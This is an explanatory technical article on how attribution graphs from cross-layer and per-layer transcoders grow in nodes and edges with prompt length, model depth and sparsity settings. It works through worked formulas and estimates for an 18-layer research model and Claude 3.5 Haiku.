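# How attribution graphs grow in nodes and edges as language models get larger and deeper

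## What an attribution graph is and what gets counted

An attribution graph is a map of the computation a language model performs when it predicts the next word of a particular text. The nodes are the words of the prompt, the internal units (called features) that are active on it, terms for whatever those units don't account for, and the candidate next words. Each edge has a number that measures the direct effect of one node on another. The method comes from Anthropic, where Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues demonstrated it on an 18-layer research model in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

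The growth rate of these graphs helps researchers estimate how much work it would take to reverse-engineer a large model. Someone reading a graph has to work out what each feature stands for and then follow the edges between them. If a model with twice as many layers yields twice as many nodes and edges, the work per prompt grows in proportion to the number of layers. If the edges quadruple, the work grows faster than that, and an explanation that a researcher can manage for a small model may be out of reach for a large one. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed for years mainly to reverse-engineer models completely, but now gives more of its effort to safety work that should be useful sooner. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues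 (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers still need the growth rate to judge whether the older programme is feasible.

### From neurons to features

The models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A typical layer consists of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and each head uses a pattern of weights that determines how much it takes from each position. The MLP passes the residual stream at each position separately through a set of artificial neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual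 stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Most published attribution graphs use features as nodes instead of neurons. Neurons are seldom exactly zero, so nearly all of them would appear in every graph, and many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons. That explanation is now disputed, though most published graphs predate the dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was wrong even for the image model that supplied much of the early evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts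 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers obtain features by training a transcoder, an auxiliary network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder has far more units than the residual stream has dimensions, and it is trained to keep almost all of them at zero on any given token.

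Transcoders come in two designs. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) substitutes for a single MLP, and its features write only to that layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, gives the two definitions side by side, and the first half is the same in both. An encoder matrix turns the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ into a list of feature activations $a^{\ell}$. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues trained, this step is

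$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The designs part ways at the decoder. A PLT reconstructs the MLP output at layer $\ell$ from $a^{\ell}$ alone. A CLT adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every layer before it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

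Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstructed output and $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is the matrix that carries features of layer $\ell'$ to the output of layer $\ell$. In a 17-layer CLT, a first-layer feature has 17 separate decoder vectors, while a last-layer feature has one. For a model with $L$ layers, a CLT has about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a PLT with the same number of features, so it takes a lot of compute to train. But one CLT feature can replace a chain of near-identical PLT features in successive layers, which shortens the paths through the graph.

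L0, the average number of features active per token, is the standard measure of a transcoder's sparsity. Some publications count it per layer and others sum it over all layers. The two figures differ greatly in a deep model, because the sum is the per-layer average times the number of layers. An L0 is therefore of little use for comparing graphs without knowing which count was used.

### The local replacement model

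Replacing a model's MLPs with a trained transcoder gives a replacement model, which roughly copies the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest CLT for the 18-layer model on prompts that excluded easy cases, where the original model was more than 80% confident. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. Small errors in early layers compound in later ones, so to study a single prompt they build a local replacement model, which is closer to the original.

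The analyst first runs the original model on the prompt and records all its internal values. Next, the analyst replaces each MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction of its output and, at every layer and token position, adds an error term, a constant vector equal to the true MLP output minus the reconstruction. The new model now reproduces every activation and output of the original run exactly. Finally, the analyst freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which a transformer divides the residual stream to control its scale) at their values from that run.

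The match is exact only for that prompt, because the error terms and frozen values are specific to it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Even an exact match in output doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, so a graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or boosting features in that model and checking whether the downstream effects match the graph's predictions.

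Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators makes direct effects linear. In the original model, the effect of one internal value on another depends on many others, because attention weights must sum to one, denominators change with the whole residual stream, and neurons switch on and off. With the patterns and denominators held constant, attention and normalisation become fixed linear operations. The transcoder's features bypass the neurons' nonlinearity by writing directly to the MLP's output. Doubling a feature's activation now doubles its direct contribution to any later feature, and contributions from different sources add. Each feature still has a nonlinear threshold, so strictly the linearity applies to its pre-activation, the total input before the threshold.

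### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node. Each token of the prompt has an input node. Each feature has a node at every token position where it is active, so a feature active on three tokens accounts for three nodes. Error nodes represent the error terms, one for each MLP at each position. Output nodes represent candidate next tokens, and the analyst has to limit how many to include because a vocabulary can contain many thousands of tokens. The open-source library introduced in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ten most likely tokens, or the smallest set that covers 95% of the probability if that set is smaller.

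Edges start at input, feature and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges only, since the transcoder offers no account of where an error came from. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, the edge weight in a CLT graph is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\,\ell \to c_t,\,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

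The first factor, $a_s$, is the activation of the source. Inside the sum, $W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the vector that the target uses to read the residual stream. The matrix between them, $J$, is the frozen Jacobian, which describes how a vector written into the residual stream at one place arrives at another. It sums over every route through residual connections and attention heads, but leaves out routes through an MLP, because those go through other features and their effects are therefore indirect.

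In a made-up example, a source in layer 3 has activation 2, and its target is in layer 6 on the same token. Attention carries nothing between them, and normalisation changes nothing. The source writes at layers 3, 4 and 5 before the target reads. The dot products of those three decoder vectors with the target's encoder vector are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05, which sum to 0.35. Multiplying that sum by the source's activation gives an edge weight of 0.7. A feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation, so if the target's pre-activation is 1.4, half of it came from this source.

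With PLTs, the source has a single decoder vector, so the sum has only one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form. Either way, each pair of nodes gets one number and therefore one edge, however many layers and attention heads lie between them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains that the software runs one backward pass through the frozen model for each target node, which gives the weights of all edges into that node.

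### The acronym example

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with a made-up organisation. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG", a single token. Their graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features that respond to "Digital" feed features that promote a D in the right place in the acronym, and the other two words work the same way for A and G. These letter features feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole, which in turn feed the output. Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output, an effect that attention carries without passing through any other feature. When the researchers suppressed the features for a word, the features for its initial weakened, as expected from the graph.

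The word National has hardly any influence in this graph, although the model must somehow take account of the N that the prompt already supplies. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that National matters mainly by affecting where the attention heads look, which the method cannot detect. A graph with frozen attention shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token. For some prompts, this means the graph leaves out the most important part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" without explaining how the model picked that token out. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover this by breaking attention scores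 down into contributions from pairs of features. Node and edge counts from the original method do not include these contributions.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The "size" of a model's graph can mean any of four counts. The figures below all come from the CLT work of Ameisen and colleagues.

| Quantity | What counts as one | What sets it | Reported size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
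| Features in the dictionary | A learned unit, active or not | The analyst's choice before training | Up to 10 million (18-layer model) and 30 million (Claude 3.5 Haiku), all layers together |
| Active features | A feature active at one token position | Sparsity of the transcoder, length of the prompt | 88 per token (18-layer model) and 235 (Haiku), measured on the largest CLTs and summed over layers |
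| Nodes after pruning | A node of any type that survives the cut | The pruning threshold as well as the raw graph | Often hundreds per graph |
| Supernodes | A group of nodes with similar roles | The judgement of the person reading the graph | In the acronym graph, six features in one group and a single feature in another |

The dictionary lists every feature the transcoder can detect, but only a small fraction of them appear in any one graph. In the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, roughly one feature in 110,000 is active on an average token. A larger dictionary also doesn't necessarily produce a larger graph. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on that model, and L0 stayed roughly level as the dictionaries grew, while the reconstructions improved.

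Most nodes in the raw graph, the graph as first computed, are active features. At 88 active features per token, a ten-token prompt would have about 880 feature nodes (a derived figure). Even short prompts can produce millions of edges between them, too many to read, so analysts prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold. Comparing one model's raw count with another's pruned count would therefore show about a tenfold difference even if the models were identical.

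Supernodes, which group several features into one box, correspond even less directly to anything in the network. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. The published diagram puts them in one box because all that matters here is that the word begins with D. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automated method they tried covered all the groupings they needed. The number of boxes depends on what the diagram's maker wanted to show, so it doesn't indicate how the underlying graph grows.

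## What sets the number of nodes: active features per token

Anyone who knows the length of a prompt, the number of layers in the model and the number of features active on each token can work out how many nodes the raw graph has. Let $n_{t,\ell}$ be the number of features active at token position $t$ and layer $\ell$. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a model with $L$ MLP layers, the total is

$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} n_{t,\ell} \;+\; LT \;+\; T \;+\; K$$

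The four terms count the feature, error, input and output nodes, in that order. The number of output nodes, $K$, was below three in the cases Ameisen and colleagues studied.

If $s$ is the average number of active features per token, summed over layers (the L0 in its summed form), the formula simplifies to

$$N \approx T(s + L + 1) + K$$

The largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained had an L0 of 88 for the 18-layer model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table applies the formula to a ten-token prompt to calculate counts for raw graphs built on those two CLTs.

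| Type of node | Formula | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature | $Ts$ | 880 | 2,350 |
| Error | $LT$ | 170 | 10 per MLP layer (number of layers undisclosed) |
| Input token | $T$ | 10 | 10 |
| Output | $K$ | Usually 1 or 2 | Usually 1 or 2 |

The 18-layer model has 17 error nodes per token because its first layer has no MLP. Its total is about 1,060 nodes, and Haiku's is at least 2,360 plus the error nodes. Real graphs will vary around these figures, because L0 is an average over many tokens and some tokens activate more features than others.

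Prompt length can outweigh the difference between the two models. At these averages, a 27-token prompt on the 18-layer model has about as many feature nodes as a ten-token prompt on Haiku. Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows linearly with input length. On long prompts, this slows the computation and makes the matrix of edge weights too large to handle. The extra nodes don't all need separate interpretation, though, because Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar incoming and outgoing edges.

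In the formula, depth affects the number of both error nodes and feature nodes. The number of error nodes is proportional to the number of MLP layers. The number of feature nodes is too, but only if the average number of active features per layer stays the same. In the 18-layer model, that average is about five per token (88 divided by 17). It may differ in a deeper model because a single CLT feature can write to many layers, and it also depends heavily on how researchers train the transcoder.

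### How training determines the number of active features

A transcoder has to reconstruct the MLP outputs accurately while using few features, and these aims conflict. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs to minimise the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

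The first part is the squared difference between the reconstructed and true MLP outputs. In the second, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the combined length of its decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. The tanh is zero for an inactive feature and approaches one for a strongly active one, so the penalty is roughly $\lambda$ times the number of active features. Activating a feature therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than about $\lambda$.

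Suppose five candidate features would lower the error on some token by 5, 3, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the first three are worth activating. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 leaves only the first two, and lowering it to 0.5 adds the fourth. Actual training is messier, because features overlap and the same weights have to work for billions of tokens. But the number of active features still depends on both the model, which determines how much each feature contributes, and the cutoff researchers set.

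Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that such values gave interpretable results in their graph interface. The figures of 88 and 235 therefore partly reflect that target. With a weaker sparsity penalty, the same two models would have produced larger graphs from the same prompts.

Other methods give the analyst even more direct control. A top-k transcoder keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token, which caps the L0 before training starts. The software library that Hanna and colleagues built also lets analysts cap the number of nodes. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph outward from the output, adding the most influential nodes at each step. They stop at a preset number of nodes, so the node count of such a graph gives no information about the model.

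The size of the dictionary has a less predictable effect. The 18-layer model's L0 stayed roughly level as its dictionary grew, possibly because of feature splitting. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrower ones, each active in fewer contexts. If a general feature splits into ten narrow ones and only one is active on a given token, the graph gains no nodes even though the dictionary has nine more features. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in Haiku, using twelve prompts that the model completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and features seemed to become less general as the CLT grew.

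### Whether the larger model explains the larger count

Haiku's L0 is 2.7 times that of the 18-layer model. The details Ameisen and colleagues give for their largest CLTs show that the two measurements differed in several ways besides model size.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, summed over layers | 88 | 235 |
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
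| Sparsity penalty | The same for every dictionary size | Raised as the dictionary grew |
| Training text for the CLT | Pretraining data | Pretraining and fine-tuning data |
| Tokens used to train the CLT | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| MLP layers | 17 | Undisclosed |

Depth alone could explain the difference in L0. If Haiku had about five active features per layer, like the 18-layer model, its L0 of 235 would imply about 45 MLP layers. Anthropic has not disclosed how many layers Haiku has, so outsiders can't check whether it has more active features per layer than the small model or just more layers.

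The sparsity penalty further complicates the comparison. Ameisen and colleagues raised it for the larger Haiku dictionaries because L0 otherwise increased with dictionary size. They raised it enough that L0 fell as the dictionaries grew, so the smaller Haiku CLTs had L0 values above 235. The 18-layer model's L0 hardly changed across its dictionary sizes. Comparing smaller CLTs for the same two language models would therefore have given a ratio above 2.7.

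The CLTs' training text differs because the models were trained differently. The 18-layer model has only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general text. Haiku was also fine-tuned into an assistant, and its CLT was trained on both pretraining and fine-tuning data. Some of Haiku's additional active features could reflect this wider range of text.

There is still some evidence of a real difference between the models. At a constant penalty, larger dictionaries left L0 roughly unchanged in the 18-layer model but raised it in Haiku. In the terms of the example above, a larger dictionary gave Haiku more features worth activating on the same token. Haiku's CLT also used more features but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately, with an error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Weakening the penalty to narrow that gap would have raised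 Haiku's L0 further.

The larger model therefore probably needs more features per token for an equally complete description, but we don't know how many more, and the ratio of 2.7 is a poor estimate. A better test would take several models from one family, train their transcoders on the same text, and adjust each transcoder's sparsity penalty until the reconstruction errors matched. We could then compare the number of active features across the models using the resulting L0 values. Ameisen and colleagues did not run this comparison.

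### The same sum in both models

Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models on one prompt, "calc: 36+59=". They included the prefix "calc:" because the 18-layer model adds much better with it. Haiku doesn't need the prefix, but they kept it so that the prompts would match. On all addition problems with operands from 0 to 99, the 18-layer model's top answer was right 98.6% of the time and Haiku's was right every time.

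Haiku's graph has several parallel paths. One path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup table" feature for that pair of endings, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, for example by combining "roughly 36" and "roughly 60" into "a sum near 92". The paths then converge on 95. The 18-layer model's graph has similar families of features, but they are less precise.

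The lookup-table step follows from the way a feature adds up its inputs. Take a hypothetical feature that is active whenever two numbers sum to 5. Its pre-activation is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so the values for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as the values for 1+3 and 2+4:

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If the feature is active on both sums on the left, at least one value on the right must also be above the threshold, so the feature would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore can't be computed directly from the two numbers and needs an intermediate layer of features that detect particular combinations. This holds at any model size, so a larger model can't avoid the intermediate layer just by having more features.

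On this task, the larger model uses much the same types of step as the smaller one. Any extra nodes in its graph would have to come from finer distinctions, additional features doing similar jobs, or features unrelated to the sum. Ameisen and colleagues published an interactive graph for each model but did not state how many nodes either contains. If the prompt is seven tokens long, the average L0 values imply about 620 raw feature nodes for the 18-layer model and about 1,650 for Haiku. These estimates are rough, since a short arithmetic prompt may activate more or fewer features than ordinary text.

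The only published count for arithmetic comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who list 2,931 distinct features that are prominent on two-digit addition problems in the 18-layer model. These features are pooled over many prompts, so the figure can't be used as the node count of a single graph. The paper gives no matching figure for Haiku.

### Sizes reported for individual Haiku graphs

Lindsey and colleagues published interactive Haiku graphs alongside their case studies, but they don't give the total number of nodes in the text. They write that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, but don't specify its size. They report counts only for parts of graphs.

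In a study of how Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the multilingual supernodes contain 27 features, of which 20 were active on all three prompts. Although the prompts mean the same thing, only ten of those 20 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active without influencing a particular output enough to survive pruning.

Another partial count comes from a case where Haiku does addition inside a longer text. Given a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the publication year 1995, in effect by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Lindsey and colleagues recognised five features from the simple addition graphs, here combined with two groups of features about when journals were founded. The surrounding text adds far more nodes than the calculation does. At an L0 of 235, a 100-token passage would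 have about 23,500 raw feature nodes (a derived figure), roughly 14 times the estimate for the bare sum.

Counting the nodes in the interactive graphs would not reliably show how the two models compare, because the published graphs are pruned. Lindsey and colleagues pruned theirs again after marking certain nodes to keep. They also merged the error nodes of all layers into one per token, which on a ten-token prompt would reduce the 18-layer model's 170 raw error nodes to ten. The graphs also don't show how deep Haiku is, because a node's vertical position represents the longest path to it from the input tokens, not its layer.

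Reading time gives a rough sense of a graph's practical size. Lindsey and colleagues write that, when the method works, an experienced reader can spot key mechanisms in a Haiku graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture with interventions on the model can take longer.

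## Why edges can grow faster than nodes as layers are added

An attribution graph has far more edges than nodes. A ten-token prompt on the 18-layer model gives about 880 feature nodes, but around 200,000 pairs of those features can have an edge between them. Adding layers can increase the number of pairs much faster than the number of features, depending on how researchers set the transcoder's sparsity. The edge counts that follow are for raw graphs and are calculated from average L0 values, not counted in real graphs.

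### The number of possible edges

A feature can directly affect another only if it is in an earlier layer. Features in the same layer all read the residual stream before that layer's MLP writes to it, so they can't affect one another. The source feature must also be at the target's token position or an earlier one, because attention in these models carries information only forwards through the text.

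A model with $L$ MLP layers has $L(L-1)/2$ ways to choose an earlier and a later layer. A prompt of $T$ tokens has $T(T+1)/2$ ways to choose the two positions, counting each position paired with itself. Suppose $k$ features are active at every layer and position. Each choice of layers and positions then allows $k \times k$ edges, so the maximum number of feature-to-feature edges is

$$E_{\max} = k^2 \times \frac{L(L-1)}{2} \times \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

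The number of feature nodes is only $N_f = TLk$.

A toy model with three layers, a two-token prompt and two active features per layer and token has 12 feature nodes. There are three pairs of layers and three pairs of positions, counting each position paired with itself. Each combination allows four edges, so there are 36 possible edges. With six layers, the number of nodes doubles to 24 and the number of possible edges grows fivefold to 180. In a deep model, doubling the layers multiplies the possible edges by slightly more than four.

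The formula is the same for PLTs and CLTs, since a pair of nodes has at most one edge in both. A PLT feature writes to only one layer's output, but the residual stream carries that output to every later layer, so the feature can have a direct edge to a feature in any later layer.

Substituting $N_f$ into the formula gives a more convenient version:

$$E_{\max} = \frac{N_f^2}{4}\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)\left(1+\frac{1}{T}\right)$$

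Both brackets are close to one unless the model is very shallow or the prompt is very short, so the number of possible edges is about a quarter of the square of the number of feature nodes. Depth affects this number mainly because it can add nodes, and extra nodes have much the same effect if they come from a longer prompt or a weaker sparsity penalty. For instance, lengthening a prompt from 10 to 20 tokens doubles the nodes and multiplies the possible edges by 3.8.

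### Constant sparsity per layer or in total

If $k$ stays the same as a model gets deeper, nodes grow in proportion to $L$ and edges roughly in proportion to $L^2$. Qwen3 1.7B has 28 layers and Qwen3 14B has 40, so the larger model would have 1.43 times as many nodes. The number of layer pairs rises from 378 to 780, so it would have 2.06 times as many possible edges.

The result is very different if the total number of active features per token, $K = Lk$, stays the same. Replacing $k$ with $K/L$ gives

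$$E_{\max} = \frac{K^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right) \times \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

As $L$ grows, this approaches $K^2/2 \times T(T+1)/2$, which doesn't depend on depth. A deeper model has more pairs of layers, but each layer has fewer active features, and the two effects almost cancel. The table compares the two assumptions on a ten-token prompt, starting from a 28-layer model with ten active features per layer.

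| Derived raw counts, ten tokens | 28 layers | 40 layers | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature nodes, 10 features per layer | 2,800 | 4,000 | 1.43 |
| Possible edges, 10 features per layer | 2.08 million | 4.29 million | 2.06 |
| Feature nodes, 280 features in total | 2,800 | 2,800 | 1 |
| Possible edges, 280 features in total | 2.08 million | 2.10 million | 1.01 |

PLTs trained to a set L0 per layer fit the first assumption. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders that Google DeepMind released for the Gemma 3 models. The PLTs that cover every layer were trained with the same two target values of L0 per layer, 10 and 100, in all five model sizes. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, later measured the L0 of the sparser set at one layer, two-thirds of the way through each model. The averages were 45, 47,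 47 and 41 for the models with 26, 34, 48 and 62 layers, well above the target of 10 but nearly level across sizes. If the other layers behave similarly, the graph for the deepest of these models would have about 2.2 times as many feature nodes as the graph for the shallowest, and about 4.8 times as many possible edges.

Using PLTs doesn't guarantee a constant $k$, though. At the same relative depth, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an L0 of 19 for Qwen3 1.7B, 35 for 4B, 44 for 8B and 56 for 14B, using PLTs with dictionaries of equal size. If those values hold throughout each model, the largest model has 4.2 times as many feature nodes as the smallest and about 18 times as many possible edges. The extra layers account for a factor of 2.06 in the edges, and the higher $k$, which is squared in the formula, for a factor of 8.7. The 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers, but the 8B model would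 have 58% more possible edges because its $k$ is higher. Some of the rise in $k$ could come from how the transcoders were trained, as with the comparison of Haiku and the 18-layer model.

The second assumption fits a CLT tuned to a total L0, which is how Ameisen and colleagues trained theirs. McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, 270M and 1B, using L0 targets of 50 and 150 for each model. These targets appear to be totals, because training starts from the sum of the single-layer L0 values and lowers L0 to the target. If training reached those targets, the two models' graphs for the same prompt would have about the same number of feature nodes and possible edges, even though the models differ in depth.

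The total number of active features per token in a CLT can also grow with depth if its designers choose to scale it. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. For each token, their method ranks the features from all layers together and keeps the 360 with the highest scores. They arrived at 360 by allowing ten features per layer. The same rule would give a 72-layer model 720 features per token, and its graphs would have about four times as many possible edges, just as with PLTs. Edge growth therefore depends on how the total changes with depth, which a CLT's architecture doesn't determine.

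### Estimates for the 18-layer model and Haiku

The totals for the two Anthropic models differ, at 88 and 235 active features per token. With 17 MLP layers and a ten-token prompt, which has 55 permitted pairs of positions, the 18-layer model has about 200,000 possible feature-to-feature edges:

$$\frac{88^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{17}\right) \times 55 \approx 200{,}000$$

Haiku's depth is undisclosed, but it has little effect on the number of possible edges once the total number of feature nodes is known. Haiku would have about 1.4 million possible edges with 17 MLP layers, and at most about 1.5 million with any number of layers. That is 7.1 to 7.6 times as many as the 18-layer model has, while Haiku has only 2.7 times as many feature nodes. Nearly all of the difference arises because possible edges grow roughly with the square of the number of feature nodes, and 2.7 squared is about 7.3.

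The table extends the estimate to longer prompts. The Haiku edge counts are upper limits.

| Derived raw counts | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18-layer model, feature nodes | 880 | 2,200 | 8,800 |
| 18-layer model, possible edges | 200,000 | 1.2 million | 18 million |
| Haiku, feature nodes | 2,350 | 5,875 | 23,500 |
| Haiku, possible edges | 1.5 million | 9.0 million | 139 million |

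Ameisen and colleagues write that the number of edges can reach the millions even for short prompts, but they don't specify a model or prompt length. This is consistent with the estimates, in which Haiku passes one million possible edges at nine tokens and two million at twelve. The 18-layer model passes one million at 23 tokens, still only a sentence or two.

These counts leave out edges to or from other types of node. On the ten-token prompt, the 18-layer model's error nodes have about 39,000 possible edges to features, and the input tokens have about 5,000. Each output node adds roughly 1,000. With one output node, the total is about 245,000.

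Greater depth still adds edges when $K$ is constant, because a deeper model has more error nodes and each one can affect every active feature in later layers. The number of these edges is $K(L-1)/2$ for each permitted pair of positions, so it grows almost in proportion to depth. If Haiku had 45 MLP layers, which would give it about the same average number of active features per layer as the 18-layer model, its error nodes would add about 280,000 edges on a ten-token prompt.

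### How much the assumptions matter

The formula assumes that active features are spread evenly over the layers, but Zhuo and colleagues found more of them in the middle layers. They compared a method that keeps exactly ten features in every layer with their own, which divides the 360 features among the layers during training. With their method, most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features each, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, while the last layer received only 0.9. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct, so extra features were most useful there. The last layers needed few features of their own because earlier features also write to them.

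They also trained a CLT with JumpReLU, the activation function that Anthropic used. The CLT averaged 452 active features per token across all layers, above the target of 360. The average for a single layer ranged from 1.35 to 28.5.

For an uneven spread, let $k_\ell$ be the number of active features in layer $\ell$. The number of possible edges for each permitted pair of positions is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(K^2 - \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} k_\ell^2\right)$$

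The sum of squares is smallest when every layer has the same number of features, so an even spread gives the most edges for a given total. An uneven spread loses few edges in deep models, because pairs within the same layer are a small fraction of all pairs. For example, 360 features spread evenly over 36 layers give 63,000 possible edges per pair of positions. Any spread with the same total and the measured extremes of 0.9 and 14.4 features per layer would have at most about 1% fewer. For the JumpReLU CLT, the reduction is at most about 3%. Assuming an even spread therefore has little effect on the estimates, at least if the spread in the Anthropic CLTs is similar.

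Using an average L0 is riskier because variation between prompts raises the mean number of possible edges somewhat above what that average implies. A prompt whose tokens each activate 20% more features than average has 44% more possible edges, while one whose tokens each activate 20% fewer has 36% fewer. The mean of those two prompts is 4% above the figure for an average prompt. The method of Zhuo and colleagues avoids this problem because it fixes the number of active features on every token.

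### Why an edge count needs a cut-off

The formula also counts every permitted pair of nodes as an edge. This is almost literally correct, because an edge weight comes from multiplying long vectors, and the result is rarely exactly zero. The residual stream directly connects features on the same token. Features on different tokens can interact only through attention, but attention weights are rarely exactly zero either. On a ten-token prompt, 45 of the 55 pairs of positions depend on attention, and many of the resulting edges will be extremely weak.

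Many of the connections also have no function. Ameisen and colleagues point out that millions of features share the residual stream, so all of them are connected to some degree, even those that are never active together. They call the unwanted connections interference. To see how common interference is, they sampled 1,000 features from their pruned addition graphs for the 18-layer model and computed the weights of all their connections along the residual stream. Most of the weights were small, and most of the smallest linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Even among extremely large positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share linked such features.

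An attribution graph includes only features that are active on its prompt, which removes most of these idle connections, but the remaining ones may not matter. Without a cut-off, the edge count is effectively the number of permitted pairs, which is determined by the number of nodes and their positions. We therefore can't use it to learn how the model's computation is organised.

A cut-off makes the edge count more informative, but the count then depends on the rule used. Consider a made-up target feature with four incoming edges of 0.9, 0.4, 0.06 and −0.02, which add up to a pre-activation of 1.34. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* removes edges whose absolute weight is below a fixed value. A cut-off of 0.1 would leave two of the four edges, and 0.05 would leave three. The cut-off can also be relative to the target. *ADAG* (2026), which describes an automated system for building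 and labelling graphs of neurons, keeps a neuron only if its contribution to the output exceeds a set fraction of the output's value. If the same rule were applied to the edges in this example, a threshold of half the pre-activation would leave one edge, and a tenth would leave two. Hanna and Ameisen keep the strongest edges that together account for 98% of the total influence. The top two edges here make up 94% of the total absolute weight and the top three 98.6%, so three would remain.

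These rules can also give different growth rates as models get larger. On a ten-token prompt, the average feature has about 230 possible feature sources in the 18-layer model and up to 650 in Haiku. If pre-activations are of similar size in both models, Haiku's are split among more edges, so each edge will tend to be weaker and a fixed cut-off will remove a larger share of them. The edge count would then seem to grow more slowly than under a rule based on shares of the total.

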